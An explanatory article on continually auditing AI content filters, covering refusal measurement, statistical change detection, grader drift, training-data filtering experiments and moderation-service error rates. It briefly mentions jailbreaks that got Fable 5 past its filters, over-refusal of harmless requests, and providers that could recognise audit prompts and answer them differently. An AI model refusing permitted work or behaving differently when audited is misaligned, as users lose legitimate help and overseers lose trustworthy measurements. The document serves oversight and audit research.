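# Continual auditing of content-filtered AI systems and the role of ethics review boards

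## What content filters do, what an audit is, and what an ethics review board is

A content filter is any step that keeps some content out of an AI model's training data or its answers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn to write text from huge collections of it, and the companies behind them filter these models at several points. They do this mostly to stop a model from helping with things like weapons or fraud, and sometimes to obey a law or to keep a competitor from copying the model. Filters let some harmful material through and block some ordinary questions, and companies adjust them often, sometimes without announcing it. An audit checks what a filter does against a stated standard. An ethics review board is a standing group that reviews projects or policies on ethical grounds, and it can ask whether the standard itself is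 a good one.

### The path of a request

Suppose a biology student asks a chatbot how a virus gets into a human cell. The earliest filtering happened when the developer chose the training data. The developer may have removed technical papers on dangerous viruses, in which case the model never learned part of what a full answer needs. Later the developer trained the model further, on examples and ratings of good answers, and taught it to decline some kinds of request. A refusal is an answer in which the model declines all or part of a request.

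Once the question arrives, system instructions apply. The company running the chatbot puts this text ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A homework app might use it to keep the model from giving medical advice. Many services also run safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that label a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed. One classifier can stop the student's question before it reaches the main model, and another can cut off the answer while the main model is writing it. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which of these layers shaped it. The Oversight Board, the outside experts who rule on disputed posts at Meta, faced this limit in its study of model refusals, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board could measure what the models wrote but could not establish why they wrote it.

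An AI system can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released Claude Fable 5, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous to offer the public unfiltered. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a classifier flags a request about, say, cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. The company reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The student's question would probably have gone to Opus too, since the filter passed most biology requests to it at launch.

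The student would still have got an answer, quite possibly a good one, so an audit that counts only refusals would record no filtering. Refusal counts can also depend on a setting. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 has one option that refuses flagged requests and another that hands them to Opus. Two auditors could therefore put the same questions through the same classifiers and report very different refusal rates. Even with the notices, professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

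Anthropic also planned to filter, without notice, requests that looked like work on building the most advanced language models. The launch documentation, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes, described making Fable's own answers less useful, for example by rewriting the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, rather than refusing the request or switching models. After an outcry, Anthropic made the limits visible and apologised, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If that means three requests in ten thousand, a random sample of 1,000 requests has roughly a one in four chance of containing at least one affected request. Before the limits were visible, an auditor who found one would have seen only a mediocre answer.

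### Misses and false blocks

A miss is harmful content that the filter lets through. For example, a chatbot might write a fake bank text message for someone who wants to steal strangers' passwords. A false block is legitimate content that the filter stops. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch sent its writer to the weaker model. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer.

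Lowering one of these errors usually raises the other. A common kind of classifier gives each request *x* a score *s(x)* for how harmful it looks, and the filter stops every request that scores at or above a threshold *t* chosen by the company. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that score below *t*, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate requests that score *t* or more. Some legitimate requests score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates the two groups completely. If the company lowers *t*, the filter stops more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones.

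In a hypothetical example, a filter screens a million requests, 100 of them harmful. It misses 10% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, which makes 10 misses and about 10,000 false blocks. If the company lowers the blocking threshold so that the filter misses only 5% but wrongly blocks 2%, it prevents five misses and adds about 10,000 false blocks. The change is well worth making if those five requests would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but not if they would only have produced rude poems.

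Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are likely benign. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. According to the same post, researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its filters so that it identified software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

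A better classifier can sometimes reduce both errors at once. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from and retrained it. Biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company also checked that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and ambiguous research content, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a looser threshold.

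People can also disagree about what counts as a legitimate request. Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters with the next version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* acknowledges that part of the drop came from a change of policy, under which the model may now look for software vulnerabilities but not write attacks that exploit them. If a security engineer asked for help finding vulnerabilities before the change, the filter was right to step in under the company's rules at the time, but it was a false block judged by the engineer's honest purpose. An auditor has to choose one of these standards and write it down before counting anything.

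Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) observe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that research on generative AI has focused much more on misses than on false blocks. They also cite earlier audits in which moderation systems were more likely to wrongly flag content about people's identities. The average false-block rate can look low even when most false blocks affect one group of users.

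### What makes a check an audit

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something complies with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. Much useful testing does not meet this definition.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but someone still has to decide whether a given score is acceptable, such as whether refusing 4% of the test questions is too many. Filters can also make scores harder to interpret on benchmarks unrelated to safety. When Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on a test of computer use, the model scored zero on every task where a filter intervened; on other benchmarks, weaker Opus models completed the flagged tasks. Anthropic says this probably lowered the scores, which therefore reflect the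 filters as well as the model's ability.

A company's own monitoring has the advantage of covering what people really ask. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it set a rule of keeping all the model's traffic for 30 days, partly to catch new attacks and partly to find false blocks. It has since exempted some business customers, but no outsider has comparable data. (Some outside testers withheld their private test questions because of the rule, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.) But the company decides what to measure and what to publish. Its figure of under 5% of sessions, for instance, doesn't show how many of those sessions involved a legitimate request.

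Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means trying to break the filter. A technique that gets around a filter is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak lets the user work with the model as if the filters were not there. Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early trial. This testing provides evidence about misses under attack, but it does not measure how often the filter blocks harmless questions, such as a student's question about viruses. A clean result can also soon be outdated. By June 12, three days after the launch, the US government had learned of the Amazon researchers' technique. Anthropic considers that jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

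An audit can draw on all of this evidence. It adds a standard for judging the evidence and an auditor with some independence from the people who built the filter.

Auditors vary in how independent they are. Internal auditors work for the company. They can examine training data and code, and they can get a fault repaired before release, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not find them very credible and that their results are rarely shared outside the company. External auditors may be academics, specialist firms, civil society groups or government-approved bodies. They have less reason to be lenient, but they often have only black-box access, meaning that they can send requests and read answers but cannot see the model, its data or the company's records. If they start work after release, a fault may also do harm for some time before anyone fixes it.

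Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want to combine the strengths of each by giving independent outsiders deep and secure access to confidential information. Their definition of "frontier AI auditing" requires this access. Dai and colleagues use "AI auditing" to mean nearly the opposite, studying a system from outside with no view into it. Both uses are common, so when a company says it has passed an audit, it is worth asking what the auditor could see.

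### Why one audit is not enough

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. This could have happened with an audit of Fable 5. Between June 9 and August 7, 2026, Anthropic made its limits on AI development visible, added the new cybersecurity classifier and replaced the biology classifier, all without changing the model's name. By August, flagged biology questions went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. An auditor who tested the product in launch week and published in the autumn would have described a version that was no longer available.

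Company policy also changes, which can make an audit's result out of date even when the model's answers stay the same. In February 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revised its Model Spec, the document that defines how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the revision as a commitment to "intellectual freedom". No idea was inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model did not cause significant harm. The company still forbade detailed instructions for building a bomb, but it now encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions. A model that declined such a question might fail an audit against the new text after passing one against the old.

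OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec much better than its best system of May 2024 had. It believed most of the gain came from better training but acknowledged that some might come from policy changes. It also said it would stop publishing a blog post for every update to the Spec and directed readers to a website for the latest version, so an auditor who waits for announcements will miss some changes.

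Governments add changes of their own. Dai and colleagues mention a Trump administration policy of July 2025 that limits federal contracts to language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", and a Chinese requirement that generated content reflect "core socialist values". The US government also put export controls on Fable 5 on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone until July 1.

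Users' behavior changes too, as they share new jailbreaks and ask about events that happened after the auditor wrote the test questions. All of this supports continual audits, which the auditor repeats on a schedule and after each significant change, so that the results are comparable over time. Most audits are still one-off studies, as Dai and colleagues found when they built AI Watchman, a system that regularly gives the same material to several models.

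### Four kinds of ethics review board

Suppose a continual audit shows that, per million requests, a filter now misses 5 harmful ones instead of 10, but blocks 20,000 harmless ones instead of 10,000. Deciding whether this is an improvement requires a judgement about whose interests count and for how much, which further measurement can't settle. Organisations sometimes hand such questions to an ethics review board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which covers bodies with very different jobs and powers.

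Research on human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee whose main purpose is to protect those subjects. An IRB may have little role in an audit that only sends test questions to a chatbot, since such a study may have no human subjects.

Some universities have a panel that considers how a research project could affect people who don't take part in it, for instance if somebody misuses the results.

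A company advisory council advises management, which is free to ignore the advice. Schuett and colleagues cite as an example Microsoft's Aether Committee, which advises the company's leadership on the challenges and opportunities of AI.

An external board with binding power can overrule the company on at least some matters. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board. Its decisions on individual pieces of content bind Meta, while Meta must respond to its policy recommendations but doesn't have to follow them.

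## How to tell a real change in a filter from noise

A review board can weigh a filter's errors only if someone has measured them well enough to know whether they changed. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 500 harmless questions in March and gets 10 refusals, then sends 500 in April and gets 15. Refusals have gone up by half. But even if the filter stayed the same, a gap at least this large would turn up about three times in ten, because models answer partly at random and some batches happen to contain more awkward questions. The auditor does not yet have good grounds for reporting a change.

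### Building the prompt panel

An auditor can remove some of the noise by sending the same set of test requests, called a prompt panel, in every round of an audit. For AI Watchman, Dai and colleagues built a panel from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and asked each model to repeat the text. Because Wikipedia changes constantly, they used one saved revision of each page. Repeating a page is an unusual request, though, and a filter may treat it differently from a real question on the same subject. Prompts that resemble users' own are better for measuring what users experience.

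The panel of test prompts needs harmless requests to find false blocks and harmful ones to find misses. It also needs control prompts, whose outcome the auditor can predict. If a model suddenly refuses to explain how to boil an egg, the connection or the auditor's own software is probably at fault, and the auditor should find the cause before interpreting the rest of the round.

Auditors should run each prompt several times, since a model can answer a prompt one day and refuse it the next even if neither the model nor its filter has changed. When refusals of abortion-related pages rose in September 2025, Dai and colleagues reran some pages 100 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the control page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had produced no refusals in the regular rounds. At that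 rate, two single runs of the page would disagree 37.5% of the time. The reruns establish how the model behaved that September, but the size of the change is less certain because AI Watchman had sent each page only once per round before then.

The auditor saves the date, the model version, the settings and the full text of each answer in every round. The version name alone is not enough, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5's classifiers without renaming the model. Saved answers let the auditor recount old rounds if the counting rule turns out to be flawed.

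Before the first round, auditors should write down the rule for counting refusals, including whether a partial answer or a handover to a weaker model counts. Dai and colleagues counted certain error messages and any answer that contained a phrase from a list, such as "I can't comply with". They based the list on each model's first round of answers, so if a company later trains its model to decline in new words, the count will fall even though the model refuses just as often.

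The researchers also changed how they counted refusals partway through the audit. In the first round, page length was a stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals. From August 15, 2025, the researchers cut such pages to 19,000 characters, tried again, and counted only the pages that the model still refused. The change was sensible, but it could account for part of any fall in refusals around that date, even if the filter stayed the same. Auditors who have to change a rule can avoid this problem by running the old and new rules side by side for a round or two.

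Finally, the panel needs some hidden prompts, which the auditor keeps private and partly replaces each round. A company can train its model on published prompts, and it sees even unpublished ones once the auditor sends them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could recognise monitoring requests and give consistent answers only to those. If false blocks become less frequent on the public prompts but not on the hidden ones, the company has probably fitted its filter to the public set. Replacing a quarter of the hidden prompts at a time keeps most of them the same from one round to the next, which makes it easier to notice when a new batch is simply harder.

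### How many prompts a round needs

The number depends on the smallest change that the auditor wants to catch. Suppose that is a rise in refusals from 2% to 4%. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real (the power). For two separate random samples, with old rate *p₁* and new rate *p₂*, the number of prompts in each round is approximately

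*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives about 1,140 prompts per round. Small changes are expensive to detect: a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800.

A frozen panel, in which the auditor reruns the same prompts each time, makes a real change easier to detect because the auditor can see which prompts switched. If six prompts go from an answer to a refusal and none goes the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation, since six coin flips all land on the same side only once in 32 tries. In the best case, where every old refusal stays a refusal and 2% of the panel switches, about 390 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The result applies only to those prompts, and extending it to everything users ask requires an argument that the panel is representative.

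Running 100 prompts ten times each takes as many runs as running 1,000 prompts once, but it measures those 100 very precisely and provides no information about the other 900. Rewordings cause a similar problem. If a panel of 1,140 prompts consists of 114 questions in ten wordings each, and the correlation between wordings of the same question is 0.5, the panel carries about as much information as 207 unrelated prompts.

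Suppose a filter stops all 300 harmful requests in a test. A filter that misses 1% of such requests would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. So the auditor can report with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. These limits hold only if the tests are independent and resemble the requests that matter, so 300 variations on one old jailbreak provide very little evidence about a new one.

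### Many topics, many false alarms

Auditors usually want to know more than the overall refusal rate. AI Watchman sorts its pages into 52 categories and tests its chatbots every two weeks, which gives 52 × 26 = 1,352 comparisons per model each year. At the 5% level, about 68 of them would appear statistically significant even if no filter changed all year. A journalist who looked through the charts for a dramatic jump would almost certainly find one, and could probably find a news event from the same week that seemed to explain it.

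The bluntest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, leaving about 0.004% for each. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% then takes about 3,600 prompts per topic instead of 1,140, or more than 180,000 prompts a round for 52 topics. AI Watchman averages 60 pages per category, and in its abortion category two newly refused pages moved the refusal rate from 0% to 20%.

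It takes less work to treat the first alarm as a reason to retest. If the auditor retests each of the 68 false alarms, again at the 5% level, only three or four should recur. The retest needs new answers, because the ones that raised the alarm already look unusual. Auditors can also choose a few topics in advance to draw conclusions about, and label everything else exploratory.

### Checking as often as you like

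Even a corrected threshold is valid only if the auditor knows at the start how many times they will test. In practice, people test again after a news story, or keep testing because a result is nearly significant. Conventional tests are not valid when used this way. They usually rely on the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who keeps checking the p-value and stops when it is low enough is guaranteed to find a change eventually, even when there is none.

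Sequential tests use a running score to tell a real change from noise. Suppose the auditor knows that a filter used to refuse 2% of harmless prompts and wants to detect a rise to 4%. The score starts at 1. A refusal is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each refusal doubles the score. An answer is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each answer multiplies the score by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. The auditor raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

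The threshold of 20 works because, if the rate is still 2%, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98), which is exactly 1. A gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole audit, however often the auditor checks the score.

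After 100 prompts with 8 refusals, the score is 2⁸ × (0.96/0.98)⁹², or about 38, which is above the alarm threshold of 20. With 6 refusals, it is about 9. With 7, it ends just below 20, but if the seventh refusal came by the 97th prompt, the score had already reached 20 and triggered the alarm. If the true refusal rate has risen to 4%, the alarm takes roughly 400 prompts on average. If it has risen to 10%, the alarm takes about 65.

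Most of the reduction from 1,140 prompts a round comes from assuming that the old rate is known. A conventional one-sided test that made the same assumption would need about 390 prompts. The running score lets the auditor stop early when a change is large and keep going when the evidence is unclear. To cover all 52 topics, the auditor can keep a separate score for each and raise the threshold from 20 to 20 × 52 = 1,040, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% for as long as the audit runs. Detecting a rise to 4% in one topic then takes roughly 900 prompts on that topic.

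Real audits don't fully meet these assumptions. If an auditor saw 10 refusals in 500 baseline prompts, the true old rate could easily have been 3%. In that case, the score tends to creep upwards and will eventually reach 20 even if the filter hasn't changed. Clustered prompts are a worse problem, because five wordings of one question that are all refused multiply the score by 32, which is enough to trigger an alarm on its own.

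A frozen panel can also cause a false alarm. Suppose the filter refuses 2% of all harmless prompts, but a panel of 100 happens to include four that it always refuses. Each round multiplies the score by 2.2, and the fourth round sets off the alarm. To avoid this, the auditor can draw new prompts for the running score from a large bank and use the frozen panel to look for prompts that the filter starts or stops refusing.

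*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test whether a system treats two groups equally without knowing the baseline. An imaginary gambler bets on the difference between the groups. For a content filter, the auditor could send harmless questions in pairs, one about each of two religions. Suppose the gambler stakes half of her money on the filter being harsher on the first religion. Her money grows by half if the filter blocks only the question about that religion, halves if it blocks only the other question, and otherwise stays the same. If the two false-block rates are equal, she neither gains nor loses on average, whatever the rates are. The gambler adjusts each bet using earlier results, and the auditor again raises the alarm when $1 has become $20.

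Chugg and colleagues tried the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data, and compared it with a conventional test repeated on each new batch of data. Without a correction, the conventional test produced far more false alarms than its stated rate. When they corrected it by halving the allowance for error with each batch, it usually took longer than betting to detect real unfairness. Betting also worked when they swapped a fair model for an unfair one after 400 steps. However, it is not guaranteed to catch a temporary difference, so it might miss a filter that tightened only for the two weeks before an election.

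A running score reacts more slowly after a long period without change. In the 2% against 4% example, the score typically falls to about 0.002 after 1,000 prompts with no change. If the rate then doubles, the score needs about another 1,200 prompts to reach 20. To reduce this delay, Zhou and colleagues divide the gambler's initial stake among many possible starting dates, so that some money is always reserved for future changes. Each date gets only a small share of the stake, but in their experiments the version that combined this with adjustable bets found faults most often.

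Their method also lets the auditor choose each new test based on earlier results, as red-teamers do. They applied it to a system that extracted social information, such as whether a patient had stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement. This approach finds topics where a filter does badly efficiently, but it cannot produce an average refusal rate because the auditor deliberately tests weak spots more often. It therefore works best alongside a panel.

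Passing such an audit may be weak evidence that a system works, because faulty systems often passed when Zhou and colleagues gave them to auditors with weaker, pre-planned strategies. A company that reports a clean result should therefore also report how thoroughly the auditor tested the system.

### Cheap alarms for silent changes

Sending a full panel every hour would cost too much for most auditors, but if they wait two weeks between rounds, a filter could change and change back unnoticed. They can run a small test often to decide when to bring a full round forward. Most of these tests use an API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. Each address where a company serves a model this way is called an endpoint.

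*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, for example from the same endpoint in March and in April. The test measures how similar the answers are within each month and across months by counting the positions where two texts have the same character or word fragment. If answers from different months are noticeably less alike than answers from the same month, something has changed. To see how large a gap chance can produce, the auditor can shuffle the month labels many times and recalculate the gap.

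With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as compressing the model to save money or adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial endpoints with Meta's published versions of the Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave measurably different answers. One provider's copy of a small Llama model differed from Meta's version about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did.

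A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a result covers only the samples evaluated and cannot certify that a seller is honest. Similarly, testing a content filter with 25 prompts about Wikipedia articles would probably not reveal a new rule about drug doses.

According to Chauvin and colleagues, running this test every hour would cost about $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for their own method. They send the letter "x" and ask for one token (a word or piece of a word), along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Those probabilities vary between requests, but their averages are stable enough to reveal even a tiny amount of extra training. Over more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints,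 the researchers found 37 suspected changes. Almost all were in models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return token probabilities. Their method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, doesn't need them. They set the model to pick its likeliest next token every time and look for short prompts where two tokens are almost tied. Such a prompt gives different answers on different tries, and a slight change to the model usually makes it choose the same token every time. The researchers watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider's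 public log confirmed that one of these happened because it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

None of these alarms shows what changed, and the cause may have nothing to do with filtering. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 very short requests every few hours and adds up the evidence with a sequential test. When the monitor flagged one provider in December 2025, the company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier. Another provider's endpoint was so erratic that nearly every check counted as a change.

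The test can also miss a change to the filter, which is more worrying for a filter audit than a false alarm. If a company retrains a separate safety classifier and leaves the main model alone, the answer to "x" should stay exactly the same. A change in that answer is a good reason to run the full panel early, but auditors should still run every scheduled round even if the answer stays the same.

### When the measuring instrument changes

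Judgements about whether an answer is a refusal, or is harmful, can drift too, whether a person or a tool makes them. One well-documented case is Perspective, an automated tool that scores text for toxicity. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore a standard collection of about 100,000 text openings that other researchers had scored by September 2020. When they rescored the unchanged text in February 2023, the number of openings scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

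The drift also changed comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, scored each language model when it added the model and kept that score. In April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved answers of all 37 models. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place in the ranking by share of toxic answers. Comparing an old score with a new one therefore meant comparing two versions of Perspective as well as two models. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks rescore a control set of texts whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the benchmark should rescore everything.

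Many auditors now ask a language model to grade the answers, because reading thousands by hand is slow. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which some models consistently labelled too little text as abusive while others, including GPT-3.5, labelled too much. An auditor who switched from the first kind to the second between rounds would record a jump in abuse even if the answers had not changed. The same could happen without the auditor's knowledge if the grader is a commercial model that its owner updates.

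If the auditor downloads the grader's weights and keeps using that copy, the grader can't be updated without the auditor knowing. It can still be inaccurate, though, and may get worse as models begin declining requests in new ways, so people also need to label a sample of the answers in every round.

Suppose a grader flagged 30 of 1,500 answers as refusals last month and 60 of 1,500 this month, an apparent rise from 2% to 4%. People read all 60 and agree that only 30 are refusals. They also read a random sample of 300 from the 1,440 answers the grader did not flag and find no refusals. As with the perfect score on 300 harmful requests, the grader could still have missed up to about 1% of the 1,440, or 14 refusals. This month's true rate is therefore probably between 2% and 3%, and at least half of the apparent rise came from the grader. To learn whether the rate rose at all, the auditor would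 need to check last month's saved answers in the same way.

Human labels contain errors too. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which people reached only moderate agreement about whether subtly toxic statements were harmful. At least two people should label each answer without knowing which month it came from. The auditor should also mix in a few answers from earlier rounds to check whether the labellers have become stricter.

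## Controlled tests of training-data filters and safety classifiers

A prompt panel can show that a chatbot refuses more questions than it used to, but usually not which of its filters is responsible. Controlled tests study one filter in isolation. To test a training-data filter, researchers can train two models that differ only in what the filter removed from their training data, so any large difference in the models' knowledge should come from the filter. To test a safety classifier, they run it on texts already labeled harmful or harmless and count the harmful texts it misses and the harmless ones it blocks. Controlled tests support much firmer conclusions about causes than sending questions to a live chatbot, provided that the labels are right and the texts resemble what people write.

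### What training-data filters remove

The simplest way to study a training-data filter is to examine what it removed. Dodge and colleagues (2021) did this for C4, a large public collection of web text for training language models. Its makers had discarded every page that contained a word from a list of offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues found that the list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. The same words may appear in an insult and on a page where gay men discuss their own lives, so a word list can't distinguish the two.

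In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how removing text from the training data changes a model, which cannot be determined by looking at the discarded text. They trained several language models from scratch, all with the same design and amount of training. One was trained on all of the data, and the others on versions without documents that might help someone make a biological weapon.

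The filter started with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from research papers. The strict version removed every document containing at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training data. Looser versions sent these documents to a classifier, which put some of them back. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to training compute.

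On labelled test documents, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless. The harmless share was probably much higher on the open web. The researchers had the model Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and by their counts it labelled only about 11% hazardous. If those documents were typical, some 30 million of the 34.5 million documents that the strict filter removed from the main training data were harmless. This estimate is plausible because the listed terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The researchers chose to over-filter so that little hazardous text would get through. They have not released the removed documents, so outsiders cannot examine them as Dodge and colleagues did for C4.

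O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for real weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. In a second version of the test, where the models never saw the options side by side, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%. The filter therefore removed about 42% of the model's above-chance performance on the first version and all of it on the second. The researchers suspect that models can still use shortcuts on multiple-choice questions, which would make the second result the better guide.

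Filtering seemed to do little harm to general ability. The average over four general tests fell from 56.1% to 55.5% with the strict filter and rose to 57.9% with one of the looser ones. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, since two training runs rarely produce identical models. But the tests were not designed to find the most likely damage. The test for harmless biology covers high-school and college questions and leaves out virology, because virology overlaps too much with the hazardous material. It would therefore not detect whether the filter made a model worse at explaining to a student how a virus gets into a cell.

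Filtering also lasted longer than other safeguards when the researchers trained the models further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models' hazardous knowledge remained low for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, while safeguards added after the main training usually failed within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information included in their input, so a chatbot that can search the web would need other filters too.

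*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the researchers trained pairs of models with and without the high-scoring documents. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose and code. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it measures accuracy above chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. This measure is fair, but a reader who sees only "33%" may imagine a bigger change than 2.9 points. The post does not state how much data the filter removed, so readers cannot estimate how much harmless text it blocked.

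The most useful result for an auditor is that a classifier can do very well on a labelled test and still fail to reduce a model's knowledge of weapons. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written rules. It was too expensive to run on all of the training data, so the researchers used it to double-check what a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than the unfiltered one. The researchers think the artificial test documents may have differed too much from real web pages.

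Filtering may also be better at keeping models from learning facts than at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers. O'Brien's team suspects that a model can learn precise scientific facts only from the few documents that contain them, but can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. If they are right, a word list like C4's may harm minorities considerably while making models little safer.

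Few outsiders can afford such experiments. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models under a $476,000 computing contract, and they were still small and not very capable. The large companies could run such experiments on their own models, but in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the paper's authors, calls them "incredibly secretive" about their training data. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered the data for its open-weight model, especially for hazardous biological knowledge. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, no leading developer that mentioned such filtering gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked that the filtering worked.

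### Errors in commercial moderation services

Safety classifiers are much cheaper to test, because many companies sell access to them. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five services that websites use to detect hate speech. They used four public datasets with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows the results for two of them. Civil Comments contains long and mostly explicit comments, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implied prejudice.

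| Service | False blocks, Civil Comments | Misses, Civil Comments | False blocks, SBIC | Misses, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

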